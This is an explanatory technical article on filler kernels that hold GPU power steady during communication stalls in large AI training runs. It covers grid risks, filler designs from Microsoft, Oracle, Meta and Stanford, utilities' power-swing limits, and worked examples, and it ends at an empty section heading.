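# Filler kernels that hold GPU power steady during communication stalls in AI training

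## Why training power dips and what filler kernels do

A filler kernel, or filler, is a dummy computation that runs on an AI processor while a training job leaves that processor with little to do. Most of these processors are graphics processing units (GPUs), and a kernel is a program that carries out one piece of computation on a GPU. A filler runs only to draw electricity, so that the power consumption of a large cluster stays roughly level instead of dropping and recovering about once a second. Companies that train large models use fillers because the drops can harm electrical equipment and disturb the power grid. Fillers also matter to anyone judging from outside what a data centre is doing, because they hide drops that are one sign of a site training a model.

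### One iteration of training

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, in small steps. For a large model, engineers spread the work over thousands of GPUs. In data-parallel training, each GPU or group of GPUs holds a copy of the model and works on its own share of the data. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) describes the cycle. In the forward pass, each GPU runs its share of the batch through the model to produce predictions. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers to compute the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the error. The gradients differ because each GPU had different data, and the copies of the model would drift apart if each GPU applied its own. The GPUs therefore average their gradients in an all-reduce, which leaves them all with the same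 result. This is a collective communication, an exchange in which many GPUs take part at once. Each GPU then updates its weights, and the next iteration starts. Engineers call this synchronous training because no GPU can start the next iteration early.

The forward and backward passes consist largely of matrix multiplications, which keep the GPU's arithmetic units busy and bring its power close to the thermal design power (TDP), the rated limit for sustained use. During the all-reduce, the chip mostly moves data, and its power can fall nearly to the idle level. Choukse and colleagues attribute the drop to compute kernels ending, whether or not a communication kernel starts at that moment. Communication causes little or no dip when it overlaps with matrix multiplications, but when it runs alone, power stays low until it finishes.

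Running communication during computation reduces these dips, and engineers already do this for much of it. The backward pass finishes the gradients of the model's last layers first, so the GPUs can exchange those while they compute the rest. The gradients of the first layers arrive last, when no backward computation remains to cover their exchange, and the next forward pass needs the updated weights. Most data-parallel jobs therefore keep a significant synchronisation step at the end of each iteration, as Choukse and colleagues note. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, Meta's engineers Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) call the communication that computation does not cover "exposed communication". A communication stall is the part of an iteration in which a GPU computes little because it is waiting for a collective communication.

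Slow hardware makes stalls longer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its model, notes that one slow GPU can hold up thousands of others. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025), from the newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that network trouble in clusters of hundreds of thousands of GPUs sometimes leaves the processors idle for up to a few seconds. Checkpoints, when the job saves the model's state to storage, cause less frequent dips. Asynchronous training would remove the shared wait, but Choukse and colleagues say it harms accuracy and convergence.

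### How large the swings are, and how often they come

In an ordinary data centre, the power drawn by thousands of unrelated jobs rises and falls at different times, so the total stays fairly steady. In a training cluster, the servers' power rises and falls nearly together, so the total follows the pattern of a single server at a much larger scale. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* illustrates this with heatmaps of GPU activity. Ardestani and colleagues found that the power peaks of different GPUs and racks diverge by milliseconds even in synchronous training, but this only blurs the edges of a dip that lasts a few tenths of a second.

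The Llama 3 paper gave an early public account of the problem in July 2024. When tens of thousands of GPUs waited together for a checkpoint or a collective communication, the power draw of the whole data centre changed by tens of megawatts. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put that cluster at 24,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs and 30 MW of computing equipment, so the swings must have been a large part of its load. The following February, *Balance of power*, by Google engineers Gan and Ranganathan (2025), reported swings of the same order on Google's clusters. These swings were almost instantaneous, came as often as every few seconds and could continue for weeks or months.

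In August 2025, Choukse and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA published a power trace from a production training job on H100 racks. They found its energy concentrated between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or from one cycle every five seconds to three cycles a second. *EasyRider*, by Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues at Stanford (2026), found slower variation in a trace based on that one, with the largest dips about 22 seconds apart (roughly 0.045 Hz). For their simulations in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, Ko and Zhu (2025) chose iteration rates of 0.5 to 1.5 Hz, with the compute phase taking 55 to 80% of each cycle.

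Estimates of the depth of a dip differ a good deal. Ko and Zhu assume that power falls by 30% on average during synchronisation. Jensen and colleagues give 80% for an H100. Part of the difference probably comes from how much communication each job manages to hide, and part from comparing an average with a worst case. The Stanford group's best-known figure belongs to the worst case: a job on 50,000 GPUs that might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating. Per GPU that is 700 W falling to 140 W, and 700 W is the H100's full rated power. The example thus supposes that every GPU runs at its limit and that all of them drop together, and it has no room for cooling or other equipment. It is a calculation, not a measurement. (Jensen and colleagues offer Llama 3 as an instance, although SemiAnalysis's figure for that cluster is less than half as many GPUs.)

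### Why repeated swings threaten the grid

Power generation has to match consumption from moment to moment, but generators respond slowly. Jensen and colleagues report that fast gas turbines can change their output by 10 to 20 MW per minute. A turbine would therefore need about one and a half to three minutes to follow the 28 MW step in their example, which the training job reverses in less than a second. The momentum of the spinning machines on the grid absorbs small mismatches, but larger ones push voltage and frequency away from their set points. If either moves too far, protective equipment disconnects generators or loads, which disturbs the grid further. The swings can also damage equipment closer to the GPUs. Gan and Ranganathan list transformers, cables and rectifiers among the parts at risk, along with backup power systems, which wear out early because the swings keep triggering them.

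Power swings that repeat at a regular rhythm can make oscillations build up if the rhythm matches one of the grid's natural frequencies. Ko and Zhu describe training as a persistent forcing input of this kind. Choukse and colleagues place the resonances of long transmission lines below 1 Hz, those between neighbouring generating units at about 1 to 2.5 Hz, and the twisting of turbine shafts from about 7 Hz to beyond 100 Hz. The training cadence falls in the two lower bands. Shafts are exposed mainly to faster components of the load, including the harmonics of the dip. For a square wave that moves P megawatts above and below its midpoint and spends a fraction D of each cycle at the high level, harmonic number h has an amplitude of (4P/hπ)·|sin(hπD)|. A 28 MW swing with high and low phases of equal length therefore has an amplitude of about 18 MW at the cadence and 6 MW at three times the cadence.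 Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, multiply each amplitude by the grid's sensitivity at that frequency and location to estimate the resulting oscillation. A modest swing at a poorly damped frequency can therefore do more harm than a large swing at another frequency.

The usual precedent for this risk to the grid is an event in January 2019, when a faulty generating unit in Florida set off an oscillation driven by about 200 MW. The oscillation stopped only when operators took the unit out of service. Choukse and colleagues report no serious disruption from it. Jensen and colleagues describe a 2019 disturbance at 0.25 Hz, evidently the same one, but attribute it to an oscillating load and say it damaged generators hundreds of miles away. There is less evidence about AI training. Ko and Zhu cite monitoring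 reports that link data centres to oscillations near 1 Hz, while Krajacic and colleagues base their analysis of the danger on grid models. Holding power steady still seems a reasonable precaution, because a single site can now draw more than 100 MW.

### What a filler is, and where fillers came from

A filler runs during the stall and is meant to yield the GPU when the training job needs it again. It usually multiplies meaningless matrices, because that loads the units that have just gone idle. Operators could in principle run useful low-priority work instead, but the system would have to save and restore that work's state at every switch, and Choukse and colleagues expect the delay to slow both the smoothing and the training job.

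The fill fraction measures how much of the dip a filler removes. It is the share of the gap between stall power and compute power that the filler closes:

fill fraction = (filled stall power − unfilled stall power) / (compute power − unfilled stall power)

In the Stanford example, power drops from 35 to 7 MW during stalls. A filler that holds the cluster at 21 MW during stalls has a fill fraction of 0.5 and halves every harmonic in the formula above, if the cycle's timing stays the same. A fill fraction of 1 eliminates the dip. Fillers use electricity that does no useful work, which Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate costs tens of millions of dollars a year for a gigawatt-scale site.

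The Llama 3 paper called power swings an ongoing challenge and offered no remedy. Google's method of February 2025 resembled a filler. The compiler for its TPU AI chips rebalanced activity around synchronisation points inside the training program, and the swings fell by nearly half in a test. In August 2025 Choukse and colleagues described Firefly, a true filler that runs as a separate process beside the training job. They also described a power floor in NVIDIA's GB200, a minimum power level that the GPU's firmware maintains without a filler program. NVIDIA's later GB300 system combines a hardware power burner with capacitors that store energy in the rack. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* presents the company's filler as something it could deploy quickly on machines it already had. In May 2026 Ardestani and colleagues reported that Meta had run dummy kernels on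 a region-scale training cluster and that the training pulses had disappeared from the cluster's power draw.

In a June 2025 newsletter, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that engineers had built a setting called "pytorch_no_powerplant_blowup=1" to generate dummy workloads. PyTorch is the software library in which Meta and many others write their training code. Ardestani and colleagues confirm that a single environment variable switches on Meta's filler, but they do not name it. They also rejected a version that would have required substantial changes to PyTorch. The two settings may be the same, but the widely repeated name depends on the newsletter.

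Some power engineers criticize fillers. Jensen and colleagues object that they waste energy and make grid protection depend on the training software, so if dip detection fails, the full power swing reaches the grid. Their design instead smooths the load with batteries and passive filters at the rack. A site with enough storage can draw steady power without running fillers, so a steady meter reading doesn't prove that fillers are in use.

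### Why an inspector needs to tell training from inference

Proposed AI agreements would regulate training runs, and someone other than the operator would have to check compliance. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies the case in which an operator declares that a site is doing inference, which means running a finished model to produce outputs without changing its weights, but trains a model there instead. The declaration is hard to check by looking at the hardware, since the same cluster can do either job. With a power meter on the cable that feeds the building, an inspector doesn't need to trust the operator's chips or staff.

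Such a meter can detect the rhythm of training. Iterations that repeat about once a second produce a narrow peak in the power signal's spectrum. Inference servers add and remove users' requests at every step, so Kimpson and colleagues model their power as fluctuating over a broad band of frequencies with no steady rhythm. This contrast is plausible, but it comes from a model of inference, not from data-centre measurements. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the largest inference systems, which spread one model over many servers, to behave more like training than older inference systems did.

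A filler weakens this line of evidence by raising power during the stalls. An operator who complies with every rule may need one to satisfy the local utility, and an operator who is training in secret could run the same software and give the same reason. The inspector therefore needs to know what traces a filler leaves in power meters, GPU counters, temperatures and energy totals, and whether training with a filler can look enough like inference to be mistaken for it.

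## How a filler finds a gap, loads the GPU and yields

A filler has a few tenths of a second to work. It must start soon after the training job stops computing, draw about as much power as the job did, and release the GPU when the job resumes. Its designer has to choose a signal that marks the gap, a computation to run in it, a way for the two programs to share the GPU, and a rule for stopping. The stopping rule is the hardest to get right. Stopping late slows the training job, and a late stop on one GPU can hold up all the others, whereas starting late leaves a short dip in the power trace.

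### What signals a gap

Power falls when compute kernels end, whether or not communication starts then. For this reason, Choukse and colleagues reject launching the filler at each call to the communication library, the software that training code uses to carry out an all-reduce (NVIDIA's is called NCCL). Such a filler would often compete with overlapping matrix multiplications that were already keeping the power high. Computation can also stop without any call to the library, as when a machine fails. When Jensen and colleagues scaled the measured power of an H100 training job up to a 40 MW cluster, the steepest fall, 194 MW per second, came from a computation fault, which a filler running on a schedule would have missed.

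Events make better triggers when the same people write the filler and the training script. The Stanford group built an event-triggered filler to compare with its battery system. They trained a language model with 125 million parameters on two old NVIDIA Titan X GPUs in one server. The GPUs were directly linked, so only checkpoints caused dips in power. While one GPU saved a checkpoint, the script ran matrix multiplications on the other at higher power than usual to keep their combined power near its normal level. The script could time this because its own code started each checkpoint. The version that Meta's engineers rejected because it changed PyTorch also used event triggers.

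The alternative is to monitor the GPU, but its power reading may not show a training stall at all. Most operators read power through NVML, NVIDIA's standard interface for a GPU's power, temperature and utilisation. *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak* (2026), a study of power during inference, found that the NVML power reading on its GPU changed only about every half second, and that the driver might average it over as much as a second. Suppose an H100 draws 700 W for 0.7 seconds of every one-second iteration and 140 W for the remaining 0.3 seconds. A one-second average always covers one whole iteration, so it stays at 532 W, and a filler waiting for it to fall would never start.

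Meters further from the chip are even slower. In Meta's racks, the power supplies take a reading every 100 milliseconds, average the readings over one second, and send the result to a log every few seconds. Ardestani and colleagues looked into a trigger based on their power monitoring but rejected it because its time resolution was too coarse to start or stop the filler promptly.

Published figures for the delay on the GPU itself vary widely. Oracle puts NVML's reporting interval at tens of milliseconds. Choukse and colleagues give a range of 1 to 100 milliseconds for NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, and say the slower readings are more reliable. They point out that a 20 Hz power swing would require a new burst of filler every 50 milliseconds, so a counter that takes 100 milliseconds is too slow to counteract it. The figures probably vary because they cover different GPU models, drivers and counters,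 so measuring the interval on the machines to be used is safer than relying on published numbers.

Faster power counters exist. *PACER* (Jain, Morris and colleagues, 2026) measured the power of AMD's MI300X GPU once a millisecond during inference. Power that looked steady when averaged over 50 milliseconds repeatedly swung above the GPU's rated limit. Kernels in machine-learning jobs last from a few hundred microseconds to a few milliseconds, so even a one-millisecond reading can blend several of them together. This blending matters less for a filler, which has to catch gaps lasting tens or hundreds of milliseconds. But a filler with a sensitive threshold could mistake a run of low-power kernels during the compute phase for a stall.

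Power is an indirect measure of whether a GPU is busy. Firefly, the filler that Choukse and colleagues built, reads activity counters instead. Oracle measures how long a small task waits in a queue, and Meta's filler times its own instructions.

### What to run in the gap

On recent NVIDIA GPUs, a filler's matrix multiplications run on Tensor Cores, units built for this operation. The filler also needs a way to set its power. Jensen and colleagues control the duty cycle *d*, the fraction of each short time window during which the GPU multiplies matrices. It sleeps for the rest of the window. They ran the multiplications at a range of duty cycles, recorded the average power at each, and fitted a straight line:

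P(d) ≈ a·d + b

Here *b* is roughly the idle power and *a* is the extra power at full load. Solving for the duty cycle gives d = (P − b)/a for a target power P, limited to the range 0 to 1. If a GPU drew 60 W at idle and 240 W at full load, *a* would be 180 W, and a 150 W target would need a duty cycle of 0.5. The method controls only average power. The GPU still switches between full load and idle within each window, so the window has to be short enough for the power supply to absorb the ripple. Meta's filler avoids this switching by changing how many groups of threads issue instructions at the same time.

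The same control can smooth the change in power at the start and end of a job. Jensen and colleagues raised the power of both GPUs gradually, over 30 seconds for example, before the first training step and lowered it gradually after the last. Choukse and colleagues suggest that a large cluster could instead add load to different GPUs at different times.

During a stall, the all-reduce is still running and needs memory bandwidth to move gradients in and out. A filler that reads large matrices from memory competes for that bandwidth and may lengthen the stall. The safest load therefore does a lot of arithmetic on very little data.

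Malik (2026), in *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, reports criticism that dummy arithmetic wastes electricity. Jensen and colleagues calculate that cutting a 30 MW cluster's electricity use by 5% would save more than $1.3 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. This cost raises the question of why operators don't fill the gaps with a second, useful job instead.

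The main obstacle is the time a job takes to start. *AEGIS* (2025), a study of running several training jobs on one GPU, measured the delay between dispatching a job and its first activity on the GPU. Over 50 runs, the median delay was 8.2 seconds and the longest was 55.5 seconds, so a 0.3-second stall would be over long before such a job started.

An operator could start the second job in advance and keep it paused. Its data would then have to stay in GPU memory, which a large training job usually needs for itself, or move out and back at each switch. If the paused job has 10 GB of data and the link to the host computer carries 50 GB per second, moving the data in and back out takes 0.4 seconds, which is longer than the stall. This switching delay led Choukse and colleagues to prefer artificial work. A dummy multiplication has no result worth keeping, so the filler can abandon it at any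 point.

A useful job would also be bad at holding power at a chosen level, as a filler must, because its power draw depends on which kernel it is running. Jain and colleagues recorded how much arithmetic each kernel did as a GPU processed a prompt with a small Llama 3 model, and the amount varied by a factor of more than 100 between kernels within two layers of the model.

Some schedulers place other jobs in the idle slots, or bubbles, of a training run. Jensen and colleagues accept that this evens out part of the power swing between iterations, but object that it doesn't guarantee how much power a rack will draw, depends on the structure of the job, and doesn't smooth the swings during checkpoints and faults. Oracle's engineers would like the secondary work to be useful, but in practice they choose short, dense calculations that start and stop cleanly. Useful work could probably compete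 with these calculations only if it came in pieces of about a millisecond that the GPU could discard without loss, and none of the published fillers uses such work.

### How two programs share one GPU

A GPU program places its kernels in a queue called a stream, and the GPU runs the kernels in a stream in order. A filler that runs inside the training program can therefore get stuck behind an operation that is waiting. When Jensen and colleagues used an NCCL barrier to make their GPUs wait for each other at checkpoints, the barrier entered the stream as a GPU operation and blocked everything behind it, including the filler. They had to move the checkpoint barriers to Gloo, another communication library, which does its waiting on the CPU. They kept NCCL for the training traffic, where its speed matters.

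Firefly and Oracle's filler run as separate processes from the training job. Ordinarily, processes that share a GPU alternate, and each switch takes time. Both systems avoid this with NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS), which lets kernels from different processes run at the same time. NVIDIA's *CUDA Multi Process Service Overview* explains that without MPS, each process has its own storage and scheduling resources on the GPU, while with MPS, a server process holds one set that the other processes use by connecting to it as clients. The training job and the filler are both clients, so filler kernels can occupy whatever parts of the chip the training job leaves free.

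MPS was not designed to make one client yield immediately to another. An operator can limit a client to a percentage of the GPU's threads, but NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* warns that the limit reserves nothing for the other clients. Kernels from different clients may still run on the same streaming multiprocessor (SM), one of the identical blocks of arithmetic units that make up the chip. An operator can also give a client below-normal priority, but the driver treats this only as a performance hint. Because neither setting can guarantee that the filler will be gone when training resumes, the filler has to stop itself. Choukse and colleagues list faster priority scheduling in the GPU among the improvements that would remove this need.

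A filler like Firefly stops by launching no more kernels, so any kernel already running must finish before the filler releases the GPU. A matrix multiplication that takes 10 milliseconds can therefore hold the GPU for up to 10 milliseconds after training resumes, even if the software notices immediately. This favours small matrices, although launching many small kernels takes more CPU work.

Newer versions of MPS can divide a GPU into fixed partitions, each with its own SMs. According to NVIDIA's *Common Tasks*, this partly protects the other clients when one crashes, which ordinary MPS does not do. However, no client can use idle SMs in another's partition. A filler in its own partition would therefore take SMs from the training job for the whole run, and could not load the job's remaining SMs during a stall, when their power falls.

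### Pausing to read the activity counters

Once a filler is running, it keeps the GPU busy whether or not the training job has resumed, so a high power or activity reading may come from the filler alone. Choukse and colleagues note that NVIDIA's GPUs have no per-process power or activity counters. Under MPS, the usual monitoring tools attribute every client's behaviour to the server process, so they can't separate the filler from the training job either.

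Firefly periodically pauses its filler to check whether the training job has resumed. Software on the CPU collects block activity counters from the GPU every millisecond. A block is a group of threads that the GPU assigns to one SM, so the counters fall when kernels end and the SMs run out of work. When activity drops below a preset level, Firefly launches a series of matrix multiplications through MPS and scales them to the power required. During each pause, it reads the counters again. If activity stays high, the training job has resumed and Firefly leaves the filler off. If activity falls, the stall is still in progress and Firefly restarts the multiplications.

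Checking more often shortens the filler's collisions with training but leaves the filler paused for more of the stall. If it paused for 1 millisecond in every 10, for example, the average fill fraction would be limited to about 0.9, and the filler could run for up to 9 milliseconds after training resumed. Choukse and colleagues do not give the interval they used.

Firefly could raise a GPU's power to its TDP. Choukse and colleagues used MPS to help keep the training job's slowdown below 5%. They attribute this slowdown partly to the back-off method and partly to the memory and computing resources that the filler occupies. Firefly also used a considerable number of CPU cores and much of the bandwidth between CPU and GPU to process the readings every millisecond. That could become a problem as training jobs give more work to their CPUs.

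Most cloud companies give customers direct control of the GPUs they rent, so the provider can't place a filler beside a customer's job without the customer's help. The filler may also need new settings when the job changes.

Choukse and colleagues suggest that a later version could predict the next change of phase instead of waiting to detect it with the counters. This is plausible because iterations repeat fairly regularly. The filler could then stop slightly before the stall ends and avoid the collision. It would still need fast counters to handle checkpoints and faults, which do not follow the regular pattern.

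### Timing small probes

Oracle's method, called Average Elapsed Time (AET), gauges how busy the GPU is without pausing the filler. It repeatedly sends the GPU a probe, a kernel that does almost nothing, and measures the time from launch to completion. The probe runs almost immediately if the GPU is idle but waits behind other work if it is busy, so a longer time indicates a busier GPU.

The controller compares the average time with two thresholds:

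- Below the lower threshold, the GPU is idle and the controller injects filler work.
- Between the thresholds, the GPU is active and the controller holds its current course.
- Above the upper threshold, two programs are contending for the GPU and the filler yields immediately.

The middle band lets the controller work without pauses. When training stops, the time falls below the band and the controller starts the filler. This raises the time into the band, so the filler keeps running. When training resumes, the GPU has two loads and the time climbs above the band, so the filler yields. With only training running, the time returns to the band, and the controller makes no change until the next stall. The thresholds must distinguish no load from one load and one load from two. Oracle finds that the right values depend on the GPU model, the driver, the MPS settings and the behaviour of the clock,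 so it calibrates them for each machine or hardware type.

Single probes give noisy results, because their timing also depends on the driver, the CPU and other traffic to the GPU. Oracle therefore averages many probes into one sample. This creates a new problem, since probes take longest when the GPU is busy, and that is when the filler most needs to react. The solution is a cap on the waiting time. In Oracle's example, a probe time of about 20 microseconds already indicates contention, so the controller stops waiting for any probe after 25 microseconds. With 100 probes in a sample, the longest possible sample takes

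100 × 25 µs = 2,500 µs = 2.5 ms.

Oracle expects a change to show up within about two samples, for a reaction time of about 5 milliseconds. A sample of 150 probes, which Oracle also plots, would be less noisy but could take 3.75 milliseconds under the same cap.

The 5-millisecond figure depends on how the controller smooths its samples. Oracle uses an exponential moving average, which gives recent samples more weight, with an effective length of about five samples. Under the usual convention, each new sample has a weight of one third. After a sudden change, the average moves 1 − (2/3)², or about 56%, of the way to its new value in two samples, and 87% of the way in five samples, which take up to 12.5 milliseconds. A two-sample reaction is therefore realistic if the threshold is calibrated to lie no more than about halfway from the old level to the new one.

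In a job with one stall per second, training would lose at most 0.5% of its time to a 5-millisecond delay. At the start of a 0.3-second stall, the same delay leaves less than 2% of the gap unfilled. A job with ten separate gaps in each iteration could lose up to 5% of its time, so its filler should probably ignore the shorter gaps. Random variation in the delay adds to the loss in a large cluster, because the job waits for whichever GPU yields last.

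An idle GPU may also lower its clock, which makes a probe take longer and can cause the controller to detect contention that isn't there. Oracle says it corrects for this by dividing the probe time by the clock frequency, but that looks like a mistake. A probe that needs a fixed number of clock cycles takes twice as long at half the frequency, so multiplying time by frequency cancels the effect and dividing makes it worse.

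Oracle acknowledges that AET measures queueing, not power. Two kernels can keep a GPU equally busy and draw quite different amounts of power. Oracle therefore uses AET to decide when to start and stop the filler, and checks the resulting power with slower direct measurements. Each GPU needs its own high-priority CPU thread to keep the probes on time.

The evidence for AET is less detailed than the explanation of how it works. Oracle's published power trace stays fairly steady as the load alternates between active and idle, but the workload is synthetic. The company describes the loss of training performance as minimal without giving a percentage. A 5% slowdown would add ten days to a 200-day run, and Oracle says even that percentage can be too expensive when training lasts hundreds of days.

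### Timing the filler's own instructions

Meta's engineers rejected both events and power readings as triggers for starting the filler. They built one that offers work to the GPU continuously, so the only decision is when to withdraw it.

On each SM, the filler runs a configurable number of warps (groups of threads that execute together) that issue a continuous stream of Tensor Core instructions. It generates its data in the registers, the small stores beside the arithmetic units, and keeps it there. The data therefore takes no space in the GPU's main memory or shared cache, which leaves memory bandwidth for the all-reduce. Ardestani and colleagues measured a load of nearly 800 W on each GB200 GPU.

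The filler decides when to yield by timing its own instructions. A Tensor Core instruction takes a predictable time when nothing else is using the unit. If it takes longer than a precalibrated threshold, the training job is probably using the same Tensor Cores, so the filler gives up that SM but can keep loading the others. Firefly's counters and Oracle's probes both involve the CPU in every decision, whereas this test uses instructions that are already running on the GPU. The filler could in principle react within microseconds, but Meta has not published a reaction time. The paper also doesn't explain how the filler detects that an SM is free again.

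Ardestani and colleagues report that the method reduced application performance by less than 3%. Their power trace from a region-scale cluster is by far the strongest evidence that any of these systems works at the scale operators need. Slightly surprisingly, 800 W was enough to remove the training pulses, even though Meta eventually set its GPUs' power limit at 1,020 W. This is probably because communication draws some power during a stall and computation does not always reach the limit.

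Always-on filling could slow training in a way that Meta's test of contention may not detect. Some training kernels spend most of their time waiting for memory and make little use of the Tensor Cores. While they run, the filler's instructions would run at full speed, so the filler would stay on and draw power during the compute phase. GPU power managers adjust voltage and clock speed every one to a few milliseconds to keep the chip within its power limit, as Jain and colleagues describe. If the extra load pushed the GPU to that limit, the manager would slow the clock for both programs, even though nothing was competing for the training job's arithmetic units. Meta's 3% figure presumably includes any such loss in the jobs it tested, but a job with a different mix of kernels might lose more.

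### How the reported results compare

The two published percentages do not establish that Meta's filler slows training less than Firefly does. Both are upper bounds, and neither source gives the training job, the length of the run or the range of results behind its figure. The hardware may also differ. Still, one would expect Meta's filler to cause less slowdown, because it detects contention as it runs, while Firefly has to pause to check for it. Even a 3% slowdown would be substantial on Meta's cluster of about 83,000 GPUs, equivalent to losing nearly 2,500 of them.

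The Stanford group's battery system used 19% less energy than the filler in a test on the Titan X server. Much of that difference came from the filler's warm-up period, which has a large effect in a short test but would have almost none in a run lasting months. The result therefore gives little indication of how much energy Firefly or Meta's filler would waste in production.

| System | Trigger | Load | Reaction time | Slowdown of training | Scale of test |
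|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefly, by Choukse and colleagues | Starts when block activity falls below a preset level; pauses periodically to check whether to stop | Matrix multiplications through MPS, up to 100% of TDP | Not reported; counters read every 1 ms | Below 5% | GPU model and number not reported |
| Average Elapsed Time, by Oracle | Probe time below the band starts it; probe time above the band stops it | Short, dense calculations such as small matrix multiplications, through MPS; watts not reported | About 5 ms in a worked example | "Minimal"; no percentage reported | Published trace from a synthetic workload; GPU model and number not reported |
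| Always-on smoother, by Ardestani and colleagues | None for starting; yields an SM when its own instructions slow down | Tensor Core instructions on register data, nearly 800 W per GB200 | Not reported | Below 3% | Region-scale training cluster; number of GPUs in the test not reported |
| Scripted filler, by Jensen and colleagues | Checkpoints and the start and end of the job, as written in the training script | Matrix multiplications with a variable duty cycle | Not applicable; runs at scheduled points | Not reported | Two Titan X GPUs |

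## Testing whether the power is flat and the training job unharmed

Oracle, Meta and Microsoft tested their fillers on their own machines and jobs, so a cluster operator who installs one has to test it again on its own cluster. Grid operators limit how a site's power may vary, while the training team wants to lose as little speed as possible. A filler that never stopped would hold the power flat but ruin the job, so the cluster operator should measure power and training speed in the same run.

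### What grid operators limit

Choukse and colleagues describe the limits a utility may impose. A ramp limit caps how fast the site's power may rise or fall. A dynamic power range permits small, fast changes that the ramp limit would otherwise forbid. A frequency limit caps power swings at frequencies within a critical band, for example 0.1 to 20 Hz. A site can meet one of these limits and break another, so an acceptance test has to cover them all.

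Several grid operators have now published figures. IESO, Ontario's grid operator, gives its requirements in *Technical Requirements for Large Computational Loads Connecting to the Ontario Power System* (2026). California ISO's *Large Load Technical Requirements Straw Proposal* (2026) contains draft rules for California and compares them with those of other utilities. *Guide to AESO Connection Requirements for Transmission-Connected Data Centres* (Safari, Hajian and colleagues, 2026) explains the requirements of AESO, Alberta's grid operator.

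| Grid operator or utility | Ramp rate | Change within seconds | Swings at particular frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario | 20 MW/min | At most 5 MW in any 15 s | Within ±0.25% of the site's nominal power or ±2.5 MW, whichever is less |
| Alberta | 10 MW/min | Guidelines to follow | Guidelines to follow |
| California (draft) | 20 MW/min, averaged over 10 min | To be determined | To be determined |
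| Texas (ERCOT) | 20 MW/min | Below 10 MW over 5 s (proposed) | — |
| Southern Company | 20 MW/min | Below 10 MW over 4–6 s | Separate caps for several bands between 0.1 and 55 Hz |
| American Transmission Company | 30 MW/min for changes above 50 MW | Below 25 MW over 5 s | Case-by-case study |
| Long Island Power Authority | — | — | Below 10 MW from 0.1 to 5 Hz; below 3.5 MW from 5 to 55 Hz |

The differences partly reflect the strength of each grid. Alberta's grid is small and has only two alternating-current links to its neighbours. Safari and colleagues calculate that its reserves can follow a load change of at most 10 MW per minute. They also report natural oscillations between Alberta and the rest of the western grid at about 0.20 to 0.30 Hz and 0.35 to 0.45 Hz. Four-second training iterations would repeat at 0.25 Hz, inside the lower band.

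The United States still has no binding national rule. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* is advice from NERC, the body that writes reliability standards for the North American grid. NERC planned to file enforceable standards by the end of 2026.

A ramp limit alone can miss the rapid power swings that fillers are meant to smooth. California's draft averages the ramp over ten minutes, so a job on 100,000 GPUs that swung by 70 MW every second would pass. Its power could differ by at most 70 MW between the start and end of that window, an average of 7 MW per minute. The California ISO working group recognises this gap and is still developing limits on faster cycling.

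The frequency limit also needs the right units, either megawatts or a share of the site's power. Choukse and colleagues give the example of a cap of 20% of the total harmonic energy in the critical band, which would be a poor test of a filler because the percentage depends on the shape of the dip and hardly at all on its size. If a rectangular dip takes up 30% of each cycle, the component at the cadence carries 63% of the harmonic energy however deep the dip is. A filler could remove nine-tenths of the dip's depth without changing that figure.

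### A worked example

Suppose a GPU draws 1,000 W for 700 ms while it computes and 300 W for 300 ms while it waits. The cycle then repeats once a second. For a dip of depth A and length d in a cycle of length T, the formula for the harmonics of a square wave gives the component at the cadence an amplitude of

2A/π × sin(πd/T).

With A = 700 W, d = 0.3 s and T = 1 s, the component swings about 360 W above and below the average.

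Adding a filler that takes 5 ms to start and then holds the GPU at 900 W gives a fill fraction of about 0.86 once it is running. Power is still 100 W too low for the whole 300 ms, which contributes about 51 W to the swing at the cadence, and a further 600 W too low for the first 5 ms, which contributes 6 W. These two parts of the dip are centred at different points in the cycle, so they add up to about 55 W instead of 57 W. Across 10,000 synchronised GPUs, the swing falls from 3.6 MW to 0.55 MW. The example assumes the filler stops the instant training resumes, so it ignores late yielding.

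The filler removes 85% of the power swing at the cadence, and whether that is enough depends on the site. On Long Island, where the cap is 10 MW, a job on 10,000 GPUs would pass without a filler. A job on 100,000 GPUs would swing by 36 MW without the filler and 5.5 MW with it, so the filler would bring it under the cap, assuming the cap applies to each frequency separately. Southern Company's limit, which requires changes over a few seconds to stay below 10 MW, would be harder to meet. Even with the filler, power dips by 100 W per GPU, which adds up to 10 MW across 100,000 GPUs.

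The filler would miss Ontario's limit by a wide margin. If the 10,000 GPUs belong to a site with a nominal power of 15 MW, including other computing equipment and cooling, a limit of 0.25% allows ±37.5 kW, or 3.75 W per GPU. The filled GPU still swings by 55 W. Raising the filler's power to the full 1,000 W would not be enough, because the 5 ms delay alone leaves a swing of 7 W. The filler would also have to start within about 2.7 ms, or the power supplies would have to absorb the dip before it starts. Alternatively, the operator could submit the site's actual load profile and ask IESO to assess it individually.

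Short delays in starting the filler matter more at higher frequencies. The 5 ms dip contributes about 6 W at every multiple of the cadence up to a few tens of hertz, while the contribution of the longer dip generally shrinks. At 15 Hz, the filler reduces the swing in the example by 73%, from 30 W to 8 W. At 10 Hz, the unfilled GPU has no swing because exactly three cycles fit into its 300 ms stall, but the late filler creates a 6 W swing. Turbine shafts have twisting frequencies in this range, so an operator who checks only the cadence could miss the power swings that threaten the shafts.

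### Setting up the test

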